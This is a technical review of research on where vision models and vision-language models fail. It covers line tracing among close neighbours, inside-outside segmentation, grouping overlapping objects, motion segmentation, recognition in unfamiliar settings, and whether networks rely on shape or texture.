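Hong and colleagues tested whether VLMs can follow a line when nothing crosses it. They redrew the circuit task with wires of one colour and no crossings, and put coloured dots along each wire. A model had to list the dots in order and name the component at the end. Gemini 3 Flash was right for 76.7% of the wires, GPT-5.4 for 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 12.5%. Between 40% and 54% of each model's errors were jumps, in which the model started on the correct wire and then switched to a neighbouring one.

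To study these jumps, the researchers designed a test called Swirl. Each image shows a single spiral with eight dots of different colours. Winding the spiral more tightly brings neighbouring turns closer together without changing the line's length, its width or the number of dots. The low-density spirals have 1.4 to 1.8 turns and the high-density ones 2.2 to 2.7. Ten people had up to 20 seconds for each image. The table shows how often people and models listed all eight dots correctly. The models answered directly, without first reasoning in text.

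| | Low density | Moderate density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 91.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 69.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 50.3% | 8.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 87.0% | 13.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.3% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Tested only on low-density spirals, GPT-5.4 would have looked nearly as good as people. On high-density spirals, about two thirds of its errors were jumps to the dot in the same direction from the centre but one turn further out. Most of the other models made the same mistake. Gemini 3 Flash rarely did, and most of its errors fell into no clear category.

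Low image resolution is unlikely to explain the errors. The models divide an image into patches, and no patch contained more than one dot. Doubling the resolution did not substantially improve the results. The errors were also not random. Eight dots can appear in 40,320 orders, yet when a model failed on the same image in two runs, it gave the same wrong order 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

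The scores apply to these versions of the models and to direct answers, and they depend on the task. GPT-5.4 listed 78.2% of the *TraversalBench* paths correctly, although many of the paths cross themselves. The program that draws those paths keeps separate stretches apart and joins the corners with straight segments, so a model may be able to go from marker to marker without following a curve that has other lines close to it.

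### Looking inside the models

Hong and colleagues also looked for the source of the jumps in a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They kept one path the same, added neighbouring paths, and trained linear probes, a simple kind of decoder, on the model's internal activity. They trained one probe to identify a dot's colour from the activity for the patch containing that dot, and another to identify the colour of the next dot along the path from the same activity.

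| Neighbouring paths | Model's tracing accuracy | Probe for the current dot | Probe for the next dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 57.0% |
| One | 98% | 100% | 48.4% |
| Two | 28% | 100% | 36.6% |

The figures for the next dot come from the vision encoder layer where the probe did best. The vision encoder processes the image before the language model does. The figures suggest that the model retains what each dot looks like but loses information about which dots the line joins. This loss may not fully account for the jumps, though. With no neighbouring path, the model traced perfectly while the probe was right only 57% of the time, so the model must have access to information that a simple probe of one patch misses. The drop from 48.4% to 36.6% therefore can't by itself explain why tracing accuracy fell from 98% to 28%.

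When the researchers replaced the neighbouring lines with other shapes, tracing hardly got worse, so clutter alone did not cause the errors. The similarity of the neighbouring paths to the correct one also mattered. Accuracy was 76.7% when they ran parallel to it and repeated part of its colour sequence, but 99.7% when both direction and colours differed.

### Attempted remedies

Larger vision encoders made little difference to how well the probes could identify the next dot. The researchers compared two sizes of encoder in the Qwen3-VL family and two in the Gemma 4 family, where the larger one had more than three times as many parameters. Written tracing instructions did not help much either, whether a person or the models themselves wrote them. The models' instructions were largely correct (start at the beginning, follow the visible line and note each dot), but the same models did not trace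 reliably when given them.

Reasoning in text before answering had mixed effects. Most models gained little on the spirals, but GPT-5.4 improved by 55.5 percentage points at high density, where it used about seven times as much text as at low density. Petrova and colleagues also found a gain on difficult paths. GPT-5.4 Pro got 57.5% of them completely right, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. The Pro version answered only 60.4% of the questions, but 95.2% of those answers were correct, so it missed far more questions by failing to finish than by making mistakes.

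A model may score higher after reasoning without tracing any better. On low-density spirals, GPT-5.4's reasoning described the line from one dot to the next. On high-density ones, it divided the spiral into rings and tried to work out how they joined. Kimi K3 estimated the spiral's centre and sorted the dots by their distance from it. This gives the correct order on a perfect spiral without following the line, but it would fail on an irregular curve that turns back towards the centre. When Hong and colleagues gave models metro maps, the models ruled out station names from a list of candidates instead of tracing.

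## Segmentation and grouping

Segmentation divides an image into regions, for example by marking every pixel that belongs to a road or a tumour. It relies on grouping, or deciding which parts of the image belong together. In photographs, colour and texture are often enough to decide this. A network can mark a zebra by its stripes without working out where the zebra's outline closes, so high accuracy on photographs doesn't show that it can tell the inside of an outline from the outside.

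Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021), in *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, isolated the ability to tell the inside of a closed curve from the outside, which they call insideness. Each of their images shows one closed black curve on white, with no texture or recognisable object. The network has to label each pixel that isn't on the curve as inside or outside. The curve never crosses or touches itself, so the correct answer follows from the image alone, however unfamiliar the curve is. Memorising curves would not help much, because more than 10⁴⁷ different curves can be drawn in an image of 32 by 32 pixels.

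### Two exact methods

The grid below shows a U-shaped curve (#) and two white pixels, A and B.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  .  #  #  #  .
.  #  .  #  A  #  .  #  .
.  #  B  #  .  #  .  #  .
.  #  .  #  #  #  .  #  .
.  #  .  .  .  .  .  #  .
.  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

Pixel A is outside the U-shaped curve, in its notch, and pixel B is inside, but the eight pixels around each have the same pattern. A rule that uses only a pixel's immediate neighbours therefore cannot distinguish A from B.

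The ray-crossing method draws a straight line from a pixel to the edge of the image and counts how often it crosses the curve. Each crossing switches between inside and outside, and the line always ends outside, so an odd count means the pixel is inside. A line going right from A crosses the curve twice, so A is outside, while a line going right from B crosses it three times, so B is inside.

A line can also run along the curve without crossing it. In the fifth row, a line from the left edge meets black pixels in three places, but the middle stretch is the floor of the notch and has inside pixels at both ends. Counting only the black pixels with another black pixel directly below them solves this problem. This leaves two in the fifth row, so the starting pixel is correctly labelled as outside.

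The colouring method starts by colouring the border of the image, which is always outside the curve. It then spreads the colour to neighbouring pixels in rounds, stopping wherever it meets the curve. In the grid, the first round colours the top of the notch, the second reaches A and the third fills the rest of the notch. The colour cannot spread any further, so the 11 remaining white pixels, including B, are inside.

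Villalobos and colleagues proved that ordinary segmentation networks can carry out both methods exactly. For ray crossing, the first layer marks each black pixel that has another below it, and later layers add up the marks along the row. These later layers can be dilated convolutions, whose filters skip over pixels. If the gap doubles from layer to layer, the sums cover 2, 4, 8 pixels and so on, so six of these layers are enough for an image 42 pixels wide. Two final layers check whether the total is odd or even. The first of them needs 3N/2 filters for an image N pixels wide, or 63 here.

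For colouring, the researchers used a convolutional LSTM (ConvLSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what each unit keeps from one step to the next. Let X be 1 on the curve and 0 elsewhere, and let C(t) be 1 for every pixel coloured after t steps. Then

C(t + 1) = Expand(C(t)) × (1 − X),

where Expand also colours the neighbours of coloured pixels. A single 3-by-3 filter is enough for images of any size, provided that the network can take enough steps. With parameters set by hand, such a network solved every curve in the researchers' datasets.

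### Unfamiliar families of curves

The proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training has to find them. Villalobos and colleagues generated three families of curves:

- **Polar:** straight lines join points placed at random angles and distances around a centre. There are five versions, with up to 4, 9, 14, 19 or 24 points.
- **Spiral:** a corridor of varying width makes random turns until it runs out of space.
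- **Digs:** one to ten channels of random depth cut into a rectangle.

Each dataset had 95,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. In every validation and test image, at least a quarter of the curve's pixels were in different places from those of any training curve. The researchers counted an image as correct only if every pixel was right. This measure is strict, but most networks had high per-pixel accuracy, which hid their errors. A network that gets 99% of pixels right could still make a dozen mistakes in every image.

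The researchers trained several thousand networks per dataset, with different designs and settings, and reported the ones that did best on the validation images. On held-out Polar images, three kinds scored close to 100%: a network with dilated convolutions, a two-layer ConvLSTM, and a U-Net, a design common in medical imaging that shrinks the image and then restores its size. A one-layer ConvLSTM did much worse, although the proof shows that one layer is enough. It was just as inaccurate on its training images, so training had failed to find a good rule.

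The three successful networks failed when the curves changed. Those trained on Polar curves with few points did badly on Polar curves with more, although those trained on the 24-point version also worked on the simpler ones. Networks trained on only Polar or only Spiral curves failed on the other two families. Networks trained on both Polar and Spiral curves still failed on Digs, and the U-Net did worse on Digs after this combined training than after training on Polar curves alone.

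Pretraining on photographs did not solve the problem either. The researchers retrained the last layer of DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation network at the time, on Polar and Spiral curves. It got 36.58% of held-out images from those families completely right, but only 2.18% of Digs images. Because it did badly even on the familiar families, this result is weaker evidence about generalisation than the failures of networks with near-perfect held-out scores.

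### What the networks had learned

To see what the dilated network had learned from Polar and Spiral curves, Villalobos and colleagues looked at the nine test images that most strongly activated each unit. Some units in the second layer responded to local patterns such as two close parallel lines. One in the sixth layer responded to the space at the centre of a spiral. Detecting these patterns helps with the training curves, but a Digs curve need not contain the centre of a spiral. The images that activate a unit most can only suggest what it does, though they fit the network's failures well.

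The two-layer ConvLSTM produces an answer after every step, so its intermediate results can be inspected. The researchers helped it by setting its initial state to mark the border of the image as outside. After training on Polar and Spiral curves, it had learned to spread colour inward from the border but not to stop at the curve. It also spread colour from the curve itself, in both directions.

### Training on small images

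Recurrent networks are hard to train when they have to take many steps, because the training algorithm must calculate how an early step affected an answer given much later. Smaller images need fewer steps, so Villalobos and colleagues trained recurrent networks on small images and let them run for longer on large ones.

For this they created a fourth family, Random Walk, whose curves wander at random until they return to their starting point. They trained the two-layer ConvLSTM and a simpler recurrent network on Random Walk images from 8 to 42 pixels a side, then tested both on full-size images from the original three families. The best training size was 18 pixels for the ConvLSTM and 14 for the simpler network. Trained at these sizes, both networks segmented at least 80% of the images in every family completely correctly. After training on 42-pixel images, both networks segmented less than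 40% of the Spiral and Digs images completely correctly.

The comparison with full-size Random Walk images matters because the researchers had changed both the family of training curves and the image size. The new family alone did not bring the improvement. Making the images smaller did not always help, since very small images contain too few different curves.

The ConvLSTM trained on 18-pixel images now spread colour from the border and stopped at the curve, though nobody had specified this method. It had the same architecture as the network that failed, so insufficient capacity can't explain the earlier failure. The failed network's held-out accuracy hadn't revealed the fault. The researchers could therefore check separately what a network can represent, what it learns from a given training procedure and how well it scores on familiar data.

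The remedy fell short of exact colouring, which would have scored 100% in every family. In another experiment, the researchers trained the simpler network on single steps of the colouring method. About 40% of the training runs reached zero error, and with fewer than 1,000 examples the network then segmented over 99% of images in every family. But this training required knowing the method beforehand, and developers rarely know such a method for photographs. Villalobos and colleagues found no comparable remedy for feedforward networks.

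Colouring is also slow because it advances one pixel per step. The researchers cite experiments suggesting that people use a faster version, in which colour spreads quickly through wide areas and more slowly through narrow ones.

### Overlapping letters

Spreading colour from pixel to pixel is a poor way to separate touching objects. If two white letters overlap, colour that starts in one fills both. An observer who knows what letters look like can still tell which strokes belong to which letter.

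*Disentangling Neural Mechanisms for Perceptual Grouping* (Kim, Linsley and colleagues, 2019) introduced a task called cluttered ABC (cABC). Each image shows two overlapping letters, warped and pixelated so that local details are unreliable, and two white markers. The network has to decide whether both markers are on the same letter. Pathfinder is the same task with curves, which have good local cues but arbitrary overall shapes. A network should therefore do well on Pathfinder if it relies on smooth continuation, and on cABC if it relies on knowledge of objects.

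The researchers compared four versions of one network. Horizontal connections, as in the hGRU, link units within a layer. Top-down connections run from later layers back to earlier ones, so a tentative identification of a letter can influence how the network processes its strokes.

| Connections besides the feedforward ones | Pathfinder | cABC |
|---|---|---|
| None | struggled | struggled |
| Horizontal | solved | struggled, even on the easy version |
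| Top-down | struggled as paths grew longer | solved |
| Both | solved | solved |

When the letters did not touch, or differed in brightness, none of the networks had much trouble as the task got harder. Top-down connections therefore seem to help with the ambiguity that overlap creates, not just with recognising letters.

Standard feedforward networks learned one task or the other, but not both. The 50-layer and 152-layer ResNets solved Pathfinder but failed on the hardest cABC images, while an 18-layer ResNet and a U-Net did the reverse. This was partly due to the amount of data, since there were only 45,000 cABC images, a tenth of them held out for evaluation. With four times as many images, the 50-layer ResNet also learned the hardest version of cABC, but the 152-layer ResNet still did not.

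Like the 2018 Pathfinder experiment, this study tested learning from a limited number of examples, not generalisation, because it had no shifted test. But it does contain evidence that networks with high held-out accuracy had learned different rules. The researchers recruited 648 people online, half for each task, and compared their answers with the networks' answers image by image. On the hardest cABC images, the network with both kinds of connection explained 63% of the variation in people's answers that a model could be expected to explain. The U-Net explained 32% and the 18-layer ResNet 25%, although both had solved the task, and differences in accuracy did not account for the gap.

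### Clinical tests of vision-language models

Overlapping objects also cause trouble for VLMs that recognise separate objects well. The researchers who ran 22 MindSet: Vision experiments on VLMs from 2024 also gave the models 29 tests that psychologists use to assess patients' vision. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024 and compared the scores with those of healthy adults.

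On tests of object recognition, the models did slightly better than people on average. They did much worse on low-level tests, such as comparing the lengths or directions of lines, and on mid-level tests, which require grouping parts of a figure by cues such as proximity and continuity, or recognising a partly hidden shape. The models could name separate letters and simple shapes as well as people could, but their accuracy fell considerably when the letters and shapes overlapped. All three models scored below chance on matching partly hidden shapes.

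Clinicians treat a score as a sign of impairment if it is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were impaired on 18 of the 50 tests with suitable human data, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. These counts do not show how large the impairments were. On tests where almost all healthy people score near the maximum, their scores vary so little that even a small shortfall counts as an impairment.

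Some of the tests also had only five questions, and those that asked for an object's name were mostly high-level, so the format may explain part of the models' advantage on high-level tests. A clinical battery isn't strictly a shifted test, because nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on. The researchers suggest that abstract shapes are rare in web data and hard to describe in captions. The models tested were from 2024, but in the spiral tests of 2026, newer VLMs still lost track of a line among close neighbours.

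### Objects defined by motion

A camouflaged animal can be nearly invisible until it moves. People then group its parts because the parts move together, a principle psychologists call common fate. They can do this even when all they see is moving dots. *Object segmentation from common fate* (Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge, 2024) tests whether computer vision systems can segment objects this way.

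Many such systems first estimate optical flow, the direction and speed of motion at each point, and then pass it to a segmentation network. The researchers paired each of 40 optical-flow models with the same type of segmentation network. They trained the segmentation networks on 901 computer-generated videos of an object moving in front of a moving background, and left the flow models unchanged.

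The shifted test replaced each test video with 500 random dots that followed the same motion. Each dot lasted eight frames. A single frame of dots gives no information about the object, but a perfect motion estimator would give the same output for the dots as for the original video.

The researchers also tested a much older model of motion-sensitive cells in the brain, which Eero Simoncelli and David Heeger published in 1998. It treats a video as a solid block with time as the third dimension, so a moving edge leaves a slanted trace. Its filters respond to particular slants, and so to particular directions and speeds. Most optical-flow models instead extract complex features from two frames and match them. The table shows the average overlap (IoU) with the true object.

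| Motion estimator | Original videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| FlowFormer++, best on the original videos | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| GMFlow, best optical-flow model on the dots | 88.5% | 38.1% |
| 1998 motion model | 75.9% | 60.0% |

Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have rejected the 1998 model. Its filters had never been adjusted to the training videos. When Tangemann and colleagues trained its two main filter stages further, the score on original videos rose from 75.9% to 80.4%, but the score on dots fell from 60.0% to 46.8%. Training the later stages from scratch and adjusting the first gave 82.7% on original videos and 39.5% on dots. As with insideness, the architecture could represent a rule that generalised, but training for accuracy on familiar data moved the model away from that rule.

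To compare the models with people, the researchers showed 12 participants one-second videos of a shape moving among random dots and asked which of two shapes they had seen. The participants did better than every system based on optical flow, while the 1998 model did as well as the best participants. Several people reported giving wrong answers by accident, so the comparison may slightly understate human ability. The task tested segmentation indirectly, since participants identified a shape rather than marking its outline.

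Later work points to the same gap. *Time Blindness* (2025) tested video-language models on patterns visible only through motion over time. Two small open models, MiniGPT4-Video and Video-LLaVA, scored 0%, but neither represents the strongest systems of 2026. In *GenMatter*, Li, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) maintain that no existing computer vision system can segment moving objects in random dots, camouflaged textures and ordinary video alike. Their model works out which points move together as one body. They report that it succeeds in all three settings, although it relies on other trained networks to extract features from the video.

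### Texture and shape in newer networks

Some recent networks do much better on tests that remove texture from still images. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 25 pretrained vision transformers. The researchers froze each network and trained linear probes on photographs to classify patches as part of the main object or the background. The best probes classified about 98% of patches correctly. The researchers then filled the object and the background with random textures or colours, leaving the outline unchanged.

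For several networks, accuracy did not fall. Networks trained to recognise objects tended to lose more, except DeiT III. Photographers usually put the main object near the centre, so the researchers also used random shapes surrounded by background, with sizes and positions chosen to make guessing from the centre unreliable. Many probes were almost perfect on these images. Being surrounded is a simple form of insideness, but these shapes were solid patches of texture or colour and far less convoluted than a spiral.

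Probes on the early layers show why the shifted test was necessary. They did better than chance on photographs but were close to chance when the textures changed, so they had relied on cues that correlated with objects only in the photographs. The middle layers usually carried more general information. A successful probe shows that this information is easy to read from a network, but not that the network uses it. The study did not test complete segmentation systems or compare the networks with people.

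The training data can still push a segmentation network towards texture. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) compared networks, including DeepLabv3+ and the newer Mask2Former, trained on real and on computer-generated images. On interior images, those trained only on computer-generated data relied more on texture and less on shape, whatever their architecture. Altering the style of the training images generally shifted the networks back towards shape, though the size of the shift varied between architectures.

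General-purpose segmentation models have far more varied training data. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) learned from over 11 million images with a billion marked regions, and it can segment many kinds of image without further training. Low contrast, overlapping boundaries and unusual shapes can still degrade its results, according to *Evaluating Large and Lightweight Vision Models for Irregular Component Segmentation in E-Waste* (2026). These problems often occur together in industrial images, so a test would have to vary them one at a time to show which causes the errors.

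## Object recognition under changed images

A classifier can recognise a cow in a photograph by the animal's outline, the texture and colour of its coat, or the pasture behind it. These cues usually appear together in ordinary photographs, so to find out which ones a network uses, researchers have to remove a cue, damage it or make it conflict with another.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from camera traps to study how surroundings affect recognition. Biologists fix each of these cameras in one spot, where it photographs passing animals when heat or movement triggers it. All the pictures from one camera have much the same background, and no photographer chooses the framing.

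The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They took Inception-v3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it on images from ten of the locations to tell 15 kinds of animal apart. They then tested it on other images from those ten locations and on images from nine new ones. At the familiar locations, the training images came from even days and the test images from odd days, so both covered the same seasons. The table shows how often the network was wrong.

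| What the network received | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped images, counted as correct if any frame in a burst was | 5.5% | 12.1% |

New locations more than doubled the error rate in every row. A different mix of species probably doesn't explain the increase, because the two test sets had similar overall proportions of species.

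Cropping narrowed the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, which shows that much of the extra error depended on what surrounded the animal. But the network still made more than twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones. The crops still contained some vegetation, and the locations also differed in lighting and equipment, with some cameras using infrared and others a white flash. The network relied on features specific to familiar places, but these may have included more than the scenery.

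Training on more pictures from the same locations improved accuracy at new locations only slightly. In further runs with cropped images, accuracy at new locations was 80.6% when the network trained on a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Going from two training locations to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected that many more than ten would narrow the gap between familiar and new locations. They estimated that a class needed about 10,000 training examples to reach the same error rate at new locations as it did with 500 at familiar ones.

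Performance dropped less at new locations for finding animals than for naming them. Networks trained to draw boxes around the animals had an average precision (a measure of how reliably they found them) of about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones. Researchers still use the dataset. *WildIng* (2026) combines it with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna to test recognition across regions.

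For ObjectNet, introduced in 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues asked people to photograph household objects at home according to set instructions. The instructions gave the researchers more control over the surroundings and broke the usual links between objects and their settings, such as pans on stoves. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were about 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet. In a 2021 re-analysis, Ali Borji cropped each photograph to a box around the object. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, so clutter in the scene had caused part of the drop, but the networks still did far worse than on ImageNet.

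### Silhouettes and scrambled shapes

When a picture has no background, a classifier can still use the object's shape or its surface. A common view in the 2010s was that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, much as people were thought to do. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested this view on AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet, using pictures that people recognise by shape. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five highest-scoring ones.

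| Pictures | VGG-19 correct |
|---|---|
| Glass figurines | 2 of 20 |
| Outline drawings | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 20 of 40 |
| The same silhouettes in red on white | 9 of 40 |
| The same silhouettes in white on black | 7 of 40 |

The network probably used some information about shape to recognise the black silhouettes, since nothing else in them distinguished one object from another. Yet changing their colour cut the number of correct answers by more than half. For a bear whose outline consisted mostly of straight segments, the network's top answers included "warplane" and "studio couch". Baker and colleagues suspected that the network recognised short stretches of contour but not how they fit together.

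To test this idea, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and made two altered versions of each. In one version, they cut up the object and rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local contours. In the other, they gave the outline a sawtooth edge, which kept the overall shape but changed the local contours everywhere. Ten people saw each version, with each picture shown for one second.

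| Version | People correct | VGG-19 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 28% | 5 of 6 |
| Sawtooth edge | 92% | 0 of 6 |

The network and the people show opposite patterns, as the local-contour explanation predicts. The network's only error on the rearranged objects was a near miss, labelling a shirt "sweatshirt". Rearranging the parts did have some effect. On average, the network gave the correct label about 2.3 times as much probability when the object was whole.

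Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks have no access to global shape, which is a strong claim to base on six pictures. The sawtooth edge removed familiar contours, but it may also have added a misleading cue. The network often labelled the pictures as curly-haired dogs such as poodles, so it may have mistaken the teeth for fur. If so, its failure doesn't show that it would also fail to use overall shape without that cue.

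### Shape against texture

Networks may fail on silhouettes and outline drawings because these images look so unlike photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional networks), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this problem by using images that keep a natural-looking surface but combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

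The researchers made these cue-conflict images by style transfer. A program starts with two pictures, such as a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin. It adjusts the pixels of a new image until a network's internal activity matches the layout of the first picture and the texture statistics of the second. The result is a cat-shaped figure with elephant skin. They made 1,280 such images, 80 for each of 16 everyday categories, using only source pictures that all four tested networks had classified correctly.

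Ten people saw each image briefly and then chose one of the 16 categories. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. If S is the number of answers that match the shape and T is the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = S / (S + T).

The shape-bias calculation leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a network names the shape in 100 of the 1,280 images, the texture in 300 and something else in the other 880. Its shape bias is 25%, the same as that of a network that names the shape in 320 and the texture in 960. The measure therefore shows how often a network chooses shape over texture when it names one of them, but not how often it names either. This matters here because, as the researchers note, many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

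| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks were trained on ImageNet, where texture is often enough to identify an object. BagNet-9, a BagNet limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches, included the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet to test whether the training images caused the low shape bias. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the label. BagNet-9 reached only 10.0% after training on these images, which confirms that small patches were now little help.

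A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. It also generalized much better to the other kind of image. Its top five labels included the right one for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the network trained on photographs reached only 16.4% on stylized images. The architecture could therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet photographs did little to encourage this.

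### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the cue-conflict test doesn't isolate texture, and that its design favours texture for networks and shape for people. They make three criticisms:

- The "texture" contains more than texture. An image textured with chairs still has recognisable pieces of chair in it, as well as their colours.
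- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from the whole image thus receives much more evidence for the texture's category.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have prompted them to think about shape.

Another experiment by Baker and colleagues gives some support to the second criticism. They filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of a different object but left the background empty. VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's label for 23 of the 40 (58%). The similar VGG-16 chose texture in 83% of the decided cue-conflict cases. The images and the scoring also differed in other ways, so the background may not be the only reason for the difference.

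Burgert and colleagues also make a more general point. Choosing texture over shape in a conflict shows which cue is stronger there, but a network may still need shape to classify ordinary photographs. They therefore measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time and dividing the resulting accuracy by the accuracy on the original images. They did this with 800 photographs from the same 16 categories:

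- To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape as well, they shuffled a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the images to grey.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from written category names instead of icons. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that people and seven networks kept.

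| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
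| DeiT (a vision transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (a vision transformer trained on images and captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The fine shuffle is the most informative test because it leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that classified mainly by texture should do well on it. But the ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape, meaning contours and parts larger than a texture element but smaller than the object.

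The other columns weaken this conclusion somewhat. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter removed only about half of the texture, so the 79.5% probably understates how much the network relied on texture. With the same filter, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the network lost about 20%, so the network still depended on texture much more than people did. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could disrupt a network whatever cue it uses. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that modern training often alters images in ways that resemble the tests, such as blanking out parts of them, which may have helped some networks.

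People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the coarse shuffle, although they had recognised only 28% of Baker's rearranged silhouettes. A piece of a photograph can contain a whole face or wheel, with its colour and texture, whereas a piece of a silhouette has only part of an outline. So people don't need global shape to recognise photographs either, but they can use it when nothing else is available, which VGG-19 could not do reliably.

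Much of the 2018 work survives these objections. Compared with people, the four networks chose texture far more often when the two cues conflicted in those images, and they did much worse on silhouettes and edge drawings. Both lines of research also found that networks depended heavily on small-scale features. But the popular summary that convolutional networks use texture and ignore shape no longer holds. The tendency to favor texture is also not built into convolutional networks. Geirhos and colleagues had already traced it to the training images, and the two ResNet-50s in the table above differ greatly although they share an architecture.

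The cues a network relies on also depend on what its training images show. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on medical and aerial images and repeated the suppression tests. Compared with networks for everyday photographs, the medical networks generally depended more on colour and the aerial networks more on texture. Relying on texture is not necessarily a fault, because fields and residential areas seen from above differ largely in texture.

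*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) applied the cue-conflict test to 11 versions of one network that differed in their training goal. The goals ranged from only assigning labels to only learning which images are probable. Shape bias was highest in versions that combined the two. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that blurring the input to an ordinary classifier can partly reproduce the high shape bias of image-generating models. A rise in shape bias may therefore mean only that a network has lost access to fine detail, not that it uses overall shape better.

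### Noise and other distortions

A distortion can make every cue in an image harder to read without making the cues conflict. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on twelve kinds of altered image, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. The human data came from 82,880 laboratory trials. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain.

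The networks matched people on grey images and on images with swapped colours. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with blur, rotation and uniform noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount, within a fixed range, to the brightness of every pixel. As the images got worse, the networks' errors also became concentrated in a few categories. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle", while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

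The obvious remedy is to train on distorted images. Separate ResNet-50 networks, each trained on one type of distortion, all did better than people on the type they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, and the reverse was also true. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, although the evidence that people recognise objects equally well through both was only informal.

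More variety in training did not solve the problem. The researchers trained one network on eight kinds of image, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. The network learned all eight, but its accuracy on the unseen noise was only about 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%, so the noisy images still contained enough information, and a ResNet-50 could learn to use it. Training on the other distortions had not led the network to a rule that covered the new one.

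These results affect how to interpret scores on ImageNet-C, a test set that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich designed to measure robustness to common image distortions. Its 15 distortions include three kinds of noise, several kinds of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital changes such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Its summary score, the mean corruption error, divides a network's error rate on each distortion by AlexNet's and averages the results, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7. The comparison is fair only if the networks haven't trained on the same distortions, since the noise experiments show how much such training can raise a score without improving robustness to anything else. It's often unclear whether models trained on web images meet this condition.

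Training a ResNet-50 on both ordinary photographs and the repainted ones in Stylized-ImageNet lowered its corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, although it had not been trained on the test distortions. It improved on 13 of the 15 distortions. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to greater reliance on shape, which noise and weather damage less than texture. That explanation is doubtful, because training on repainted images changes more than shape bias. Burgert and colleagues cite later studies in which such training improved robustness independently of shape bias, and in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well networks generalise.

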